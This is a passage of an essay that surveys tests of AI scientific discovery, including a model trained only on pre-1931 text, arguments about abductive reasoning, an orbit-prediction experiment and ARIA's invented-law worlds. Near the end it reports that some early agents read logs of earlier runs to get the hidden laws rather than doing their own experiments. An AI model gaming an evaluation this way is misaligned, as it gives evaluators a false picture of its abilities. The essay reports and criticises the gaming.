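*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Later knowledge was difficult to keep out, because a library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction to an old one. Levine and colleagues built a filter for anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter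 version can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

All the old text also comes from scans of paper, and conventional scanning software makes so many mistakes that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts. The team also used current Claude models to teach talkie to hold a conversation, which gave it some modern habits.

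To measure the disadvantage, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web text, with the same amount of computing. The twin did better on knowledge tests, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 only halved the gap. But talkie could do a little with material it had never seen. Given some examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, it wrote a few correct programs, all either one line long or small changes to an example. For instance, after seeing a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

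Levine and colleagues think they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Nobody expected that system to discover relativity. The strongest current models would be much more interesting to test, but the test won't work on them because their training data includes text about Einstein. Until someone solves this problem, a model with a date cutoff will be far weaker than the models people most want to know about.

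We can learn little from either result. As a rough calculation, suppose you think there is a 50% chance that language models can make discoveries like Einstein's once they are powerful enough. If they can, a small model might still have only a 1% chance of doing so. Suppose also that leaks and hints give the small model another 4% chance of producing the right answer, whether or not powerful models can make such discoveries. Your 50% should then fall to 49.7% if the small model fails, and rise only to about 56% if it succeeds, because a leak or hint is the more likely explanation for its success.

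Some researchers avoid weak models by disguising the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's usual terminology and tests whether current models can reconstruct the solutions. However, a model may recognise a familiar idea under a new name, as models usually did when Gupta and Pruthi showed them a disguised paper and its original.

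Other tests use discoveries too recent for the model to have seen. In a talk on OpenAI's forum, an MIT doctoral student presented a test that turns 260 recent papers into questions that include the premises needed to answer them. GPT-5.5 did better in quantum physics than in general relativity. This is a useful test of scientific reasoning, but the creative part of the work may have been finding the right question and premises, which the original researchers had already done.

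### Whether language models can leap to new axioms

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models would fail even with better training text. His argument uses three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished, which the pharmacy's vans can illustrate:

- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. Medicines spoil in warm vans, and these medicines are in a warm van, so they will spoil.
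- **Induction** finds a rule from many cases. Every batch left in a warm van has spoiled, so warm vans spoil medicines.
- **Abduction** guesses an explanation. These medicines have spoiled, and a warm van would explain it, so the van was probably warm.

In January 2026 Zahavy wrote that language models had mastered induction and were quickly mastering deduction, but were "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that produces new axioms, the basic assumptions from which a theory follows.

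His example is general relativity, which he argues Einstein couldn't have reached by induction because Newton's theory already fitted the data almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun moved about 43 seconds of arc per century more than the theory predicted, or less than one degree in 8,000 years. Astronomers explained it by proposing another planet, Vulcan, near the Sun. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors could have reduced them only slightly with a new theory of gravity, and it might have posited an extra planet rather than curved space and time.

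Deduction couldn't have produced the theory either, because deduction needs axioms to start from. Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest. It might even avoid one of his mistakes. By 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had equations very close to the right ones, but abandoned them because they wrongly believed they didn't agree with Newton's law for weak gravity. This delayed the theory by two years.

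In Zahavy's view, the model could not produce the idea Einstein had in 1907, that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity. Einstein reached it by imagining a physical experience, and a language model has only words. For the physical sciences, the paper therefore recommends world models, which are simulated environments where a system can act and see the consequences. For example, if the simulation were good enough, the system could cut the cable of Einstein's lift and observe what happens.

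The history is persuasive evidence that Einstein was not fitting a curve to data, but a language model needn't work that way either. Zahavy grants that an AI system could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory. It could then propose many new assumptions and discard those with bad consequences. It could check whether a new theory of gravity agrees with Newton's when gravity is weak, as it must, and whether it accounts for Mercury's orbit, a test Einstein himself used in November 1915. There may be far too many possible axioms for this to work, but that is a claim about how hard the search is, and the paper doesn't establish it.

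The argument about sensation relies heavily on Einstein's description of his own thinking. Even if it is accurate, other routes may exist. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, mention that Maxwell developed his theory of electromagnetism using imaginary mechanical vortices. Physicists later threw out the vortices and kept the equations. Teachers also explain the lift experiment in words to students, most of whom have never accelerated through empty space.

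The claim that language models can't do abduction is also too strong. They do it whenever they work out the cause of a software bug from an error message. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduced a test of abductive reasoning in July and describes language models' capacity for it as poorly understood, which is more cautious than calling it structurally impossible. Zahavy's claim is more plausible if it covers only new axioms that reorganise a science.

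The disproof of Erdős's conjecture came four months after the paper. According to Science and Technology Daily, Sendhil Mullainathan thinks the model introduced some small new abstractions in the proof rather than simply using brute force. This is evidence against Zahavy if large conceptual leaps consist of many small ones, but not if inventing an axiom is a different kind of achievement. I doubt anyone can currently say which is right.

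### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Mullainathan is more sceptical about AI in physics, partly because of an experiment that he and his colleagues describe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it became very good at predicting where the planets would go next. Johannes Kepler could also predict this, from the shapes of the orbits and the planets' speeds. Isaac Newton found the force that produces the orbits:

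F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two objects, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

To see whether the model had learned anything like this law, the team trained it a little further to predict the force at each point of a path, using a small set of examples. If its predictions already relied on Newtonian mechanics, it should have been able to predict the forces on other paths correctly too. The researchers then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its answers, and got a nonsensical one. According to Science and Technology Daily, the model had a different, wrong law for each solar system.

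A simple case shows how good predictions can come without the law. If a planet moves in a circle of radius r and takes time T to go round, its position at time t is

x = r cos(2πt / T), y = r sin(2πt / T)

A model that has estimated r and T from the start of a planet's path can predict the rest. Newton's law also implies that a planet four times as far from the same star takes eight times as long to orbit it, but the model doesn't need this fact if it always sees the start of each planet's path.

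The experiment is a good warning against assuming that a system has discovered a cause because its predictions are accurate. It is weaker evidence about what a language model could discover, because the orbit model learned only to continue paths. It couldn't write down a formula, test it on a second solar system and revise it, as an AI agent can. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the force law failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason was unclear. If the cause is the network's design, a different design might succeed.

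Shalyt and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI for physics more broadly. Early programs searched for explicit equations, while many of the best-known recent systems, such as the weather model GraphCast, predict well without producing any. Their table of human and AI discoveries lists AI examples of new solutions and new equations, but has a question mark in place of an AI example of a new mathematical framework. They think AI systems most need the ability to pose the right questions and find guiding principles.

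Shalyt and colleagues also consider that an AI system might make a discovery in a form people can't understand. The Einstein Test would probably reject it, because the testers would have no theory to compare with the historical one. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that researchers might recognise such a discovery by measuring how complex or compressed the system's predictive structure is. Nobody has shown that this would work, but without such a method, people could mistake a very important result for just another accurate forecast.

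### Worlds with invented laws

Testers can invent laws of nature for an AI to discover, instead of using discoveries from history. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, tried this with an AI agent called Albert. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that produce behaviour unlike anything on Earth. ARIA keeps the details secret so that they won't appear in training data.

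Albert gets three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours. After initial exploration, one part of the agent proposes several hypotheses and experiments. Another part chooses the hypothesis most worth testing, and a third runs the experiment. They repeat this until time runs out or Albert concludes that it has found all the rules.

The results in June varied a lot between worlds. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in chemistry and all but one in the causal world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all the causal rules but only two of the chemical ones. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and some rules in those worlds were not found by any model. ARIA reports a significant improvement over the previous six months.

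The main advantage of this design is that it can test the strongest models, because knowing about Einstein doesn't help in a world with different physics. The results also make it hard to argue that a model can only restate rules it has already read. But the invented rules may resemble familiar ones, and ARIA worries that if language models helped to create the worlds, the games might favour them.

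The scoring was generous as well. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. A model with a 30% chance of finding every rule in one run would have a 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% chance of a perfect score in the best of three. ARIA also did not penalise wrong rules, so an agent could submit 50 guesses and get credit for the five that were right. In a real laboratory, someone would have to work out which five. The scoring was stricter on partly correct rules, which earned nothing.

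In early runs, some agents didn't do their own experiments and instead tried to read the logs of previous attempts, which could leak the secret laws. ARIA calls this "smart behaviour in an underspecified environment", but it made the scores meaningless as a measure of discovery, so the agency isolated the runs from one another.

The test leaves out the ability that Shalyt and colleagues consider most lacking, which is recognising that a new theory is needed. Albert knows that there are rules to find and has instruments suited to finding them, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself that gravity needed a new theory. A harder version could give an agent known laws that predict almost everything in its world, along with many irrelevant instruments, and not tell it whether anything was wrong. In half of the worlds, the known laws would be complete, so an agent that always claimed a new theory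 was needed would be wrong half the time, and one that never did would miss every real discovery.

### What each test can miss

Testers who mainly want to avoid crediting copied or useless work need a different test from those who mainly want to avoid missing a new ability.

| Test | What it measures | How it can be fooled | Main error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace Test | Whether the designer can explain a repeatable output | Nobody can fully trace a large network's output, even when it is dull | False positive; also a false negative when people understand how a good idea arose |
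| Riedl's version | Whether a work meets a judge's constraints | A competent but unoriginal work can meet them all | False positive |
| Jordanous's procedure | Whatever the evaluator has defined as creative | The evaluator can choose standards that suit the system | Either, depending on the standards |
| Word-association tests | How unrelated a system's words are | Random words can score well | False positive |
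| Einstein Test with a date cutoff | Whether a system can repeat a breakthrough from earlier knowledge | Later facts or the testers' hints can give away the answer | False positive if there is a leak; false negative if old text makes the model too weak |
| Disguised discoveries | Whether a system can reconstruct a known solution from a puzzle | The system may recognise the original | False positive |
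| Force-law test on orbits | Whether a good predictor has learned the underlying law | A model might fit the training forces without having used them to predict | False negative if the model represents the law in another form |
| Invented laws | Whether a system can find hidden rules by experiment | Old logs, familiar rules or a long list of guesses can raise the score | False positive |
| Open problems | Whether a system can solve what people have not | A wrong proof can pass until someone checks it | False negative, because a creative system may still fail |
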